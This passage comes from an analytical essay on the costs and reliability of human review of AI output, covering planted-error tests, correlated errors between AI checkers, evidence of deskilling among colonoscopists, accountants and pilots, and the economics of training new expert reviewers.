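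Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 items and the organisation adds 40 more items with planted errors. Almost 5% of the items the reviewer reads then contain an error, instead of 1%. At $6 an item, reviewing the extra items costs $240. The planted errors probably make her more alert during the test, so a one-off test may overstate her usual catch rate. Planting a few errors all year would give a fairer measure and might keep her more alert.

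### Signs of nominal review

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, writes that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature". Even before a test, an organisation's records may contain signs that its review is nominal:

- Reviewers spend less time on an item than it takes to read.
- They almost never change or reject anything.
- They approve complicated items as quickly as simple ones, without asking for more information.
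- They can't stop the system without a manager's permission.

If a reviewer's override rate is far below the AI's error rate as measured by an audit, that is strong evidence that she is missing errors. For example, if the AI is wrong on 5% of items and she changes 0.1%, she catches at most one error in 50.

Trends in reviewers' speed and acceptance rates are harder to interpret. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists checked AI-drafted reports on 756 chest X-rays. Over the course of the study, their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have become careless or learned to use the drafts well. Planting errors in the drafts could help show which happened.

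A reviewer's authority to stop the system is easier to check. A regulator can ask when a reviewer last stopped it and what happened to her afterwards. If no reviewer has ever stopped it, the company can run a drill.

An organisation can also pool its reviewers' records to detect a failing AI, which most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice. Suppose 50 reviewers each check 20 items a day, and the override rate rises from 2% to 6%. Each reviewer goes from about two overrides a week to six, which she could put down to chance, but the group goes from 20 a day to 60. Mitchell and colleagues caution that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to game it.

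### Using AI as a second checker

A second AI model costs little and doesn't get tired. How much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two models are wrong on shares *a* and *b* of the items, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the share that both get wrong is:

*a* × *b* + ρ × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 − *b*))

A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors say nothing about the other's. With equal error rates, a correlation of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same items. Suppose each model gets 8% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Out of 1,000 questions:

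| | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors | 80 | 80 |
| Errors the second model catches | 74 | 32 |
| Errors both models make | 6 | 48 |
| Second model's false alarms | 74 | 32 |

The right-hand column is closer to what researchers have found. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Choosing another company's model didn't solve the problem, because leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

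Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. A standard formula converts *n* models with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the questions were ambiguous and several of the models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found a higher correlation among newer, more accurate models.

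In both studies, the models judged the same material. A checker that consults a different source, such as the legal databases behind automated citation checkers, may share fewer errors with the model that wrote the draft. Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models shared few errors with smaller open ones, but adding the smaller models gave no better accuracy than the best group of three.

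A second model can be good value even when its errors are correlated with the first's. If it costs two cents an item, checking 1,000 items costs $20 and produces 64 disagreements, half of them real errors. A person who reviews only the disagreements, at $6 each and a 60% catch rate, would correct about 19 errors. Including the second model, that costs $404, or about $21 per correction. Reading all 1,000 items would correct 48 errors for $6,000. The extra 29 corrections cost about $190 each, so reading everything is worthwhile if an uncorrected error costs more than that.

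The danger is that people will stop checking answers that both models agree on. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". In this example, fewer than 1% of the agreed answers would be wrong if the models' errors were independent, but about 5% are wrong when the errors have a correlation of 0.56.

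## Keeping reviewers' own skills from fading

A test with planted errors measures how many errors a reviewer catches now, but she may catch fewer in five years if AI has taken over the work that kept her skilled. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators. The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths on the video. Clinics record how often doctors find a growth, so researchers can compare doctors' unaided performance before and after clinics adopt AI.

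### Two colonoscopy studies with different results

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Doctors there then worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. On AI-free days in the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4%.

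In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The detection rates in this table are for experienced doctors only.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
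| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI, 734 with it | 5,013 across the three phases |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Without AI, before it arrived | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |

The small decline in Norway could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Only the gain while they were using AI was statistically significant.

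### What could explain the difference

Both results are consistent with a real loss of two to five percentage points. Allowing for differences between the doctors, the Norwegian figures fit anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Polish figures fit a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The studies also counted different things. If doctors who have used AI start to overlook very small adenomas, the Polish measure would show it and the Norwegian one wouldn't. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI arrived as before, which suggests they mainly missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were rare, so a large change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

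The Polish clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, calls this an important gap. The patients also changed, and although the fall in detection rates remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

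The detection rate with AI is the best reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, even though AI raised detection by 8.1 points in a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Across all examinations after AI arrived, with and without it, the rate was 24.0%. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Lost skill could also do so if AI made up for only part of it, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

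The Polish doctors also seem unlikely to have forgotten so much so quickly. The data include an average of only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, while the experienced Norwegians averaged about 180 each and showed no clear loss. If AI caused the Polish fall, a change of habit seems more likely than forgetting. Both research teams cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to draw a box. A doctor used to waiting could do the same on a day without AI, then return to searching properly once AI is permanently removed.

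Pedersen and colleagues similarly suggest that the loss is temporary and appears only while doctors still use AI on other patients. A Japanese study counts against this. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. These doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, cautions that it covered only one centre and that the team included developers of the AI. The doctors also gained three years of experience during the study, which could have hidden a small loss.

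Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. Based on the evidence from all three countries, a large loss of skill within months looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

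### Accountants and pilots

Automation has had longer to affect skills in some other jobs. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that started using software in 2008 to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software calculated how much value each asset lost each year under accounting and tax rules, and produced the tax reports.

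The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but gradually stopped checking them. When the tax office asked questions, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested answers. The software was reliable, so this did no visible harm.

In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general system that couldn't do these calculations. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had entered the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants hadn't realised that the old software did this for them. The firm had to bring in consultants to correct the figures, then made its accountants attend training. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

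The firm had tried to prevent this. It had appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and pass on the material, but that person left soon after the switch. The courses were optional for other staff. One employee recalled tuning out during internal training because the software already had the rules built in.

This evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. Two of the accountants had joined around when the software arrived, so they may never have learned the harder parts of the job. But the errors in the accounts were real, and they show how long a loss of skill can stay hidden when the software works well.

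In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that the computers normally handle. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

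Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they already review a machine's work. They are supposed, by standard procedure, to check the navigation computer against a chart and make their own rough calculations, but this apparently wasn't enough to keep their navigation skills sharp. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the study session also made more navigation errors. Careful checking may therefore preserve a skill that casual checking doesn't, although better pilots may simply concentrate better. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for these pilots, so they inferred the loss of skill from the training the pilots remembered.

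### Whether a reviewer who loses the skill catches fewer errors

The colonoscopy and pilot studies measured how well people did a task without the machine. They did not measure whether people who had lost that skill also caught fewer of the machine's errors, so that has to be inferred. How safe the inference is depends on what the reviewer has to check.

In colonoscopy, finding a polyp that the AI missed takes the same skill as finding one unaided, so a doctor who gets worse at one will almost certainly get worse at the other. Dismissing a box that the AI has drawn around a harmless fold takes a different skill, because the box already shows her where to look. Likewise, a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts may still recognise a bad clause. But if she no longer does her own research, she may not know about last year's leading case and so won't notice that a brief leaves it out. Checking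 that a quotation is accurate doesn't depend on her drafting or research skills.

The accounting firm is the nearest thing to a real example. Its staff overlooked a missing step because they no longer knew, or had never known, that the step was necessary. Loss of skill is probably most dangerous when the error is an omission like this, because omissions are already the hardest errors to find.

As a rough illustration, if a reviewer who used to catch 60% of errors had her catch rate fall by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, she would catch about 47%. With a 1% error rate and a cost of $6 per check, each error caught would cost about $1,270 instead of $1,000.

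Lost skill is easy to confuse with automation bias. The British mammogram readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had missed still had the skill to find them but didn't use it when the AI was on, so practice without AI might not help them much.

Some workers report that their ability to review has declined. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff described losing skill in manual planning and in checking quality. One physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." A reviewer like this may notice an error and still let it through. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times, reports falling confidence in checking AI answers, even on simple problems. Neither study tested whether people had become worse at checking, and lower confidence could be an improvement if people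 had been overconfident before. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Short experiments give mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one in which people who had briefly used AI gave up sooner and did worse without it, and another in which participants neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting.

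Evidence on deskilling is thin in the professions that rely most on human review. Sánchez's October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and so none in radiology. For software engineering, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites only industry usage data and engineers' self-reports. For lawyers and content moderators, the case for deskilling still rests on comparisons with other jobs.

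### What it costs to practise without AI

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers do some of the work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling such sessions, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without AI.

The cost depends on how much time the AI saves. In the Mount Sinai chart-review study, a patient's record took 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with AI and checking. If staff did a tenth of the records by hand, the average time would be:

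0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 9.4 = 4.18 minutes

That is 16% more than 3.6 minutes, but less than half the time it takes to do everything by hand. The table shows the cost of other shares at the illustrative rate of $120 an hour.

| Share done without AI | Average time per record | Increase | Extra cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.72 minutes | 3% | $232 |
| 5% | 3.89 minutes | 8% | $580 |
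| 10% | 4.18 minutes | 16% | $1,160 |
| 20% | 4.76 minutes | 32% | $2,320 |

Doing some cases by hand raises the average time per case by a larger percentage when AI saves more time. If checking took only a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, then doing a tenth of the cases by hand would raise the average time by 90%. Managers will therefore be most tempted to cut these manual cases where AI has taken over the most work.

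Work done without AI may also be worse. The chart reviewers were less accurate by hand, so doing a tenth of the records that way would lower overall accuracy from 89% to about 87%. One solution is for the reviewer to do those records by hand first, then review the AI's output on them as usual. She gets practice and learns what she missed, and the final records should be about as accurate as the others. This raises the average time per record to 4.54 minutes, 26% more than only reviewing the AI's output.

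How much patients would lose on a day when doctors work without AI depends on the doctors' experience. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would probably lose little. The less experienced doctors found noticeably more with AI, so their patients could lose a good deal unless someone checked again.

Nobody knows how much practice is enough. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate fell. The Japanese doctors also had AI in only half of their rooms, but their detection rate held up. If the Polish rate fell because the doctors lost skill, doing a tenth of the work by hand would hardly have prevented it. If it fell because they stopped searching carefully, a reason to concentrate would have helped more than extra practice.

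The benefit is just as uncertain, but we can work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose doing a tenth of the work by hand prevented the fall in catch rate from 60% to 47%. With a 1% error rate, reviewers would catch about 1.3 more errors per 1,000 items. At a cost of $1,160, that is about $900 for each additional error caught. The practice would be worth paying for if a typical error cost more than that, or if the organisation needed people who could take over when the AI failed.

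### Simulation and regular tests

Simulated practice on old cases can be much cheaper than doing some current work by hand. If a reviewer spent 1,600 hours a year on chart review and did a tenth of the records by hand, the extra work would take about 220 of those hours and cost about $26,600. An hour a month on old cases would cost $1,440, plus the work of choosing the cases and settling the right answers. A radiology department could use scans from patients whose diagnosis later became clear, and a law firm could use disputes that a court has since decided. The organisation could also include rare problems that a reviewer might not meet for years. Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain pilots' thinking skills, but this doesn't show that an hour a month would be enough for a radiologist or a lawyer.

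Practice may not help much if it always covers the same cases. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. A hospital that used the same 20 scans for practice every year would probably have the same problem.

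Leaving practice to individuals doesn't work well either. Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation to maintain their skills, but only two of the 16 pilots ever flew with all of it off, and none practised the older method of navigation. The accountants also mostly ignored training until the firm made it compulsory. An organisation that wants its reviewers to practise should schedule paid time for it.

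Rules that count only recent experience can fail to catch fading skills. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots can go six months without flying before they lose the right to fly by instruments alone. Airline pilots fly regularly, but mostly with the automation on. A rule that radiologists must read a certain number of scans a year would have the same weakness if scans read with AI counted towards the total.

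Another possible remedy is to change how people use AI in their everyday work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant later scored about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had the assistant. Giving reviewers this feedback would cost less than taking them away from their work. But the participants were learners, so the study doesn't show whether feedback would keep experienced professionals from losing their skills.

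The organisation needs tests to find out whether any remedy works, because ordinary records are rarely good enough. A hospital would need about 800 of one doctor's colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after to reliably detect a fall in her detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Most of the Norwegian doctors did between 70 and 330 in each phase. Three of the six experienced doctors had lower rates at the end than at the start and three had higher ones, which is what chance alone would tend to produce.

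A yearly test, taken without AI, on 100 difficult cases with known answers would detect a large loss of skill in one reviewer, and pooled results would detect a smaller loss across a department. At a minute or two per case, the test would cost $200 to $400 of a reviewer's time. The organisation could also plant errors in the same reviewer's AI-assisted work and compare the two results over several years. If her unaided score fell but she still caught the same share of planted errors, she could safely let the skill go. If both fell, the organisation would have good reason to pay for more practice.

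## Training the next reviewers, and who pays for it

Today's reviewers will retire, and their replacements have to learn the job while AI does much of the work that people used to learn it from. Employers have mostly paid for professional training out of the money juniors bring in, and AI reduces that income.

### How juniors used to pay for their training

A new lawyer at a large firm may spend months reviewing contracts. The firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for her time, according to economist Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem* in Silicon Continent. That covers her salary and the hours partners spend correcting her. She accepts long hours and modest pay because she is picking up tacit knowledge, such as which odd clauses will cause trouble.

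Without income from a junior lawyer's work, a firm has little reason to train her. Most of what she learns is useful to any law firm, so a rival can wait until she is trained and then hire her. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem long before AI. Junior work largely solved it, because the firm earned back the cost of training her while she was still learning.

A junior usually can't pay for her own training. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that she can't borrow against tacit knowledge, because a lender can't verify or repossess it. Instead, she exchanges her labour for the training.

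Suppose a junior costs a firm $120,000 a year in pay and overheads, plus 250 hours of a senior's time at the illustrative $120 an hour, for a total of $150,000. If her work is also worth $150,000, training her costs the firm nothing on balance. If AI can do two-thirds of that work almost for free, the rest is worth $50,000, and training her costs the firm a net $100,000 a year, even though she is as able as earlier juniors were and the firm may need experts as much as ever.

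Some junior work taught very little and doesn't need replacing. Contact with experts probably matters more. Ide cites research at a Fortune 500 company in which younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. AI may reduce that contact even for juniors who have jobs. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts described AI replacing the how-to questions they used to ask seniors. The developers still asked seniors about business rules and system design, which are arguably better questions for an expert. But most felt they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

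### When training a junior stops being profitable

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Rayo model a senior training a junior who has no money. The junior can leave at any time and earn a living from what she has learned so far, so the senior passes on knowledge gradually to keep her.

A simplified version of the model shows how AI changes the arrangement. Let *X* be a fully trained worker's yearly output, *x* the junior's output when she starts, and *r* the yearly interest rate. The junior works for nothing, and stays only while the value of finishing her training is at least as great as what she could earn by leaving. On the most profitable schedule that keeps her, her output grows at the rate *r* until it reaches *X*, which takes ln(*X*/*x*) ÷ *r* years. In today's money, the senior gains:

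*x* × ln(*X*/*x*) ÷ *r*

If the senior teaches a trainee a lot at the start, the trainee produces more but has less reason to stay. The senior gains most by starting her at *X*/*e*, where *e* is Euler's number, about 2.718.

If AI can do everything that a worker with output *a* can do, nobody will pay for a junior below that level. Apprenticeships are still at least as profitable for the senior as before AI if *X*/*a*, which Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, is greater than *e*, because the junior would have started above *a* anyway. If the ratio is less than *e*, the senior has to teach the junior up to *a* before anyone will pay for her work, and then has less left to teach.

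This table applies the simplified model with an interest rate of 20%, which gives a five-year apprenticeship before AI. The dollar figures are invented.

| Trained worker's yearly output | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 2 years | $405,000 |
| $300,000 | $270,000 | 1.1 | 6 months | $142,000 |
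| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $1,104,000 |

Training can continue even when the ratio is below *e*. At 1.5, the senior still gains $405,000, which may be more than the training costs, but at 1.1 the gain probably doesn't cover them. The last row shows the hopeful case, in which AI doubles what an expert can produce and makes training more profitable than it was before AI. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between these two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

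To find out which effect is stronger, a company would have to compare what a trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone. The comparison may favor AI alone, which scored higher than doctors using AI in the diagnosis trials, though test scores may not be a good measure of output. Much of a reviewer's value also lies in preventing losses that fall on patients, opposing parties or the public. A firm that bears little of those losses may stop training reviewers even when their work is still valuable.

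The model leaves out other reasons to teach. A consultant in a public hospital doesn't slow down a trainee's education to hold on to cheap labour, and may enjoy teaching. But the hospital still has to pay for the hours that teaching takes.

### When juniors learn from weaker mentors

Counting junior jobs may not reveal a problem with training. In Ide's model, automation can slow the growth of expertise even if every junior still has a job, because more of them learn from less skilled experts.

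Suppose there are 120 juniors and each expert needs two of them, so the 60 best experts employ them all. If AI does a quarter of the juniors' work, each expert needs only one and a half, and the next 20 experts can hire too. All 120 juniors still have jobs, but 30 of them now work for experts who were not good enough to employ anyone before.

Ide assumes that people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and that each novice ends up exactly as skilled as her mentor. Skill rises over time because the best experts each teach several people. If each expert teaches *n* novices, output in the long run grows by this factor each generation:

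*n*^θ

Here θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the routine work better and more experts can find juniors to hire. But growth falls from about 30% to 10% a generation. By the third generation, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

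These values are illustrative, so they don't forecast when or whether a reversal will happen, but they show why employers might not prevent one. Juniors would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no money and already work for the lowest wages they can accept. The experts therefore have no reason to consider what those places are worth to later generations.

Ide's counter-case depends on how much of the expert's own time AI saves. Suppose AI reduces the number of juniors a project needs from two to one and a half. If it also cuts the expert's supervision time per project by a third, she can run one and a half projects at once and teach 2.25 juniors instead of two, so automation spreads the best experts' skill faster. If it cuts her time by only a tenth, she teaches about 1.7. The break-even point is a saving of a quarter.

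If an expert spends the hours AI saves her on checking its drafts, she can't use them to take on more projects or train more juniors. Quicker review would therefore help training and reduce the cost of each check.

The weakest assumption is that juniors become copies of their mentors. Juniors also learn from colleagues and from their own mistakes, and an expert with fewer juniors can give each of them more attention. There is some evidence from outside AI that the first job matters. Ide cites research showing that economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. For AI, there are only anecdotes about graduates settling for smaller firms.

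### What people learn when AI does the work

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), by researchers connected to Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment on never-skilling. Fifty-two programmers worked on two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a reviewer needs to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference.

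People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average doesn't show. This table uses figures from Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, a summary of the trial.

| How they used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
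| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been more interested. The quiz also came straight after the task. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The trial is therefore better evidence of how programmers pick up a new tool than of how a beginner becomes a programmer.

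Larger experiments on students have found both harm and benefit. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better than the other students during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 people, run by a different Liu team from the one that tested legal citations. Using AI lowered participants' later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

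Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of 211 students. One study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of the benefit remained a week later. When the researchers excluded students who broke the rules during the first test, the estimated benefit was between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified the rule-breakers. The students who gained most had used AI to explain ideas, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

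Trainers may be able to get the benefits of AI without weakening trainees' unaided skills by limiting the help it gives. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an assistant that withheld solutions and made students show their own working, which preserved their unaided performance and more than doubled their performance with AI. Raising the cost of asking for help may also work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 when asking for help cost a lot, and 1.32 when it cost little, though the evidence for a real difference was weak.

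There is less evidence on future lawyers. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 131 students preparing for a bar exam to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot acting as a tutor, or a structured simulation. All three groups used AI, so the trial can compare ways of teaching with AI but can't show whether AI causes never-skilling.

In medicine, most trials test AI built for teaching, and some results are encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes 12 residents who learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with AI support scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Each group had only four residents, but software that teaches nearly as well as an expert would save a lot of experts' scarce time.

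Using AI to teach trainees is different from using it to do their work. *AI In Dental Education* attributes never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, to courses that let students advance even though their performance depends on AI. A training programme can guard against this by requiring trainees to pass each stage without AI.

### Whether simulated practice can replace routine work

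Catalini and colleagues call the loss of training work the "Missing Junior Loop". They treat expertise as a stock that people build up through study and practice, and that runs down otherwise. They also expect AI to generate realistic practice that shortens the time it takes to master a job. A simple version of this idea is:

change in expertise = study + real practice + *s* × simulated practice − *d* × current expertise

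Here *s* is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work, and *d* is the share of expertise a person loses each year.

Suppose AI takes over 900 of the 1,200 hours of routine work that a junior used to do each year, and her employer gives her 300 hours of simulation instead. She keeps learning at the old pace only if *s* is 3. That is high but not absurd, because much routine work repeats what she already knows, while a simulation can skip the easy cases and give her immediate feedback.

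Studies of simulated patients suggest that large effects are possible. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis, includes one trial in which practising with a language model that played a patient improved clinical skills by 2.53 standard deviations, though the certainty of that evidence was low. Across nine studies of language models as personal learning aids, the average gain in clinical skills was 0.49 standard deviations, and the effect in a new setting could range from serious harm to a very large benefit. *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for students who used AI to practise interviewing patients, compared with role-play. None of these results shows that simulation can replace years of junior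 work.

In law, some of that work would be easier to simulate than the rest. In *The training crisis* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026), Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that people can learn to use AI well in weeks or months, while legal judgement takes years. Lawyers acquire it by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on dozens of negotiations, and having a senior partner harshly criticise their work.

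A firm could use its old files to give juniors practice in drafting. A junior would get everything the lawyers knew before a deal, draft the contract, and then compare her draft with the signed contract and with any dispute that followed. *The Capability Transfer* makes a similar point about historians, who learn from decisions made centuries ago by reconstructing what people knew at the time. A partner would still have to explain why the junior's draft was worse. Negotiations would be harder to simulate because much of the skill is reading people who have something to lose.

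One objection to Roberts and Wilkins is that juniors might skip the routine stage and start on harder work. Rayo thinks this could happen if universities gave graduates enough general knowledge to do things that AI can't do alone. This would work poorly if people learn the harder work by doing the routine work first, and the experiments so far are too short to show whether they do.

*The Capability Transfer* also proposes having juniors do, without help, some of the current work that AI can't yet do. Their work would be worse at first, so the firm would need to choose tasks where a senior can catch mistakes before they do damage. Juniors would get real practice, but somebody has to pay for the lower quality and the extra checking.

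Old cases with an expert's answers make good simulations for training juniors, but they are also useful training data for AI. Experts may dislike this, because by writing down what they know they help to train their own replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

### What it costs to train enough reviewers

Suppose a profession needs 1,000 expert reviewers and each works as an expert for 25 years. It then needs 40 replacements a year. If one junior in four reaches that level after five years, 160 must start each year, and 800 are in training at once. At the net cost of $100,000 a year from the earlier example, training costs $80 million a year, or $80,000 for each working reviewer. That is $2 million for each new expert, including the cost of training the juniors who don't reach that level.

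If a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, this adds $50 to each hour. An expert who costs $120 an hour costs $170 when we include what the profession pays to replace her. A three-minute check then rises from $6 to $8.50. If 1% of outputs contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, the cost per error caught rises from $1,000 to about $1,417.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

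| Assumption | Juniors in training | Yearly cost per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | $80,000 |
| Half of juniors become experts | 400 | $40,000 |
| Juniors who drop out leave after two and a half years on average | 500 | $50,000 |
| Training takes three years | 480 | $48,000 |
| Experts stay for 15 years instead of 25 | 1,333 | $133,000 |
| Each junior's net cost is $25,000 a year | 800 | $20,000 |

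Better selection saves as much as a large cut in the cost of each junior. An unaided test after the first year could help if it identified people who were unlikely to become experts, though some good reviewers develop late. The original example also counts the cost of everyone who drops out as part of the cost of producing reviewers. Many of those people will use their training in other jobs, so the cost to society is lower.

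Training would probably cost much less in content moderation. Suppose specialists train for six months, half of them succeed, and those who succeed stay for four years. Maintaining a workforce of 1,000 specialists would then require 250 people in training at any time. At a net cost of $40,000 a year per trainee, training would cost $10,000 a year per working specialist.

If AI halves the number of expert reviewers a profession needs, it also halves the number of juniors in training, to 400, and the cost of training them, to $40 million a year. The cost for each remaining reviewer stays at $80,000 a year. Employers may be tempted to save more by hiring no trainees while the surplus experts retire. Without new experts, the number would fall from 1,000 to 500 in twelve and a half years. But everyone left would be at least halfway through their career, and all would retire over the next twelve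 and a half years.

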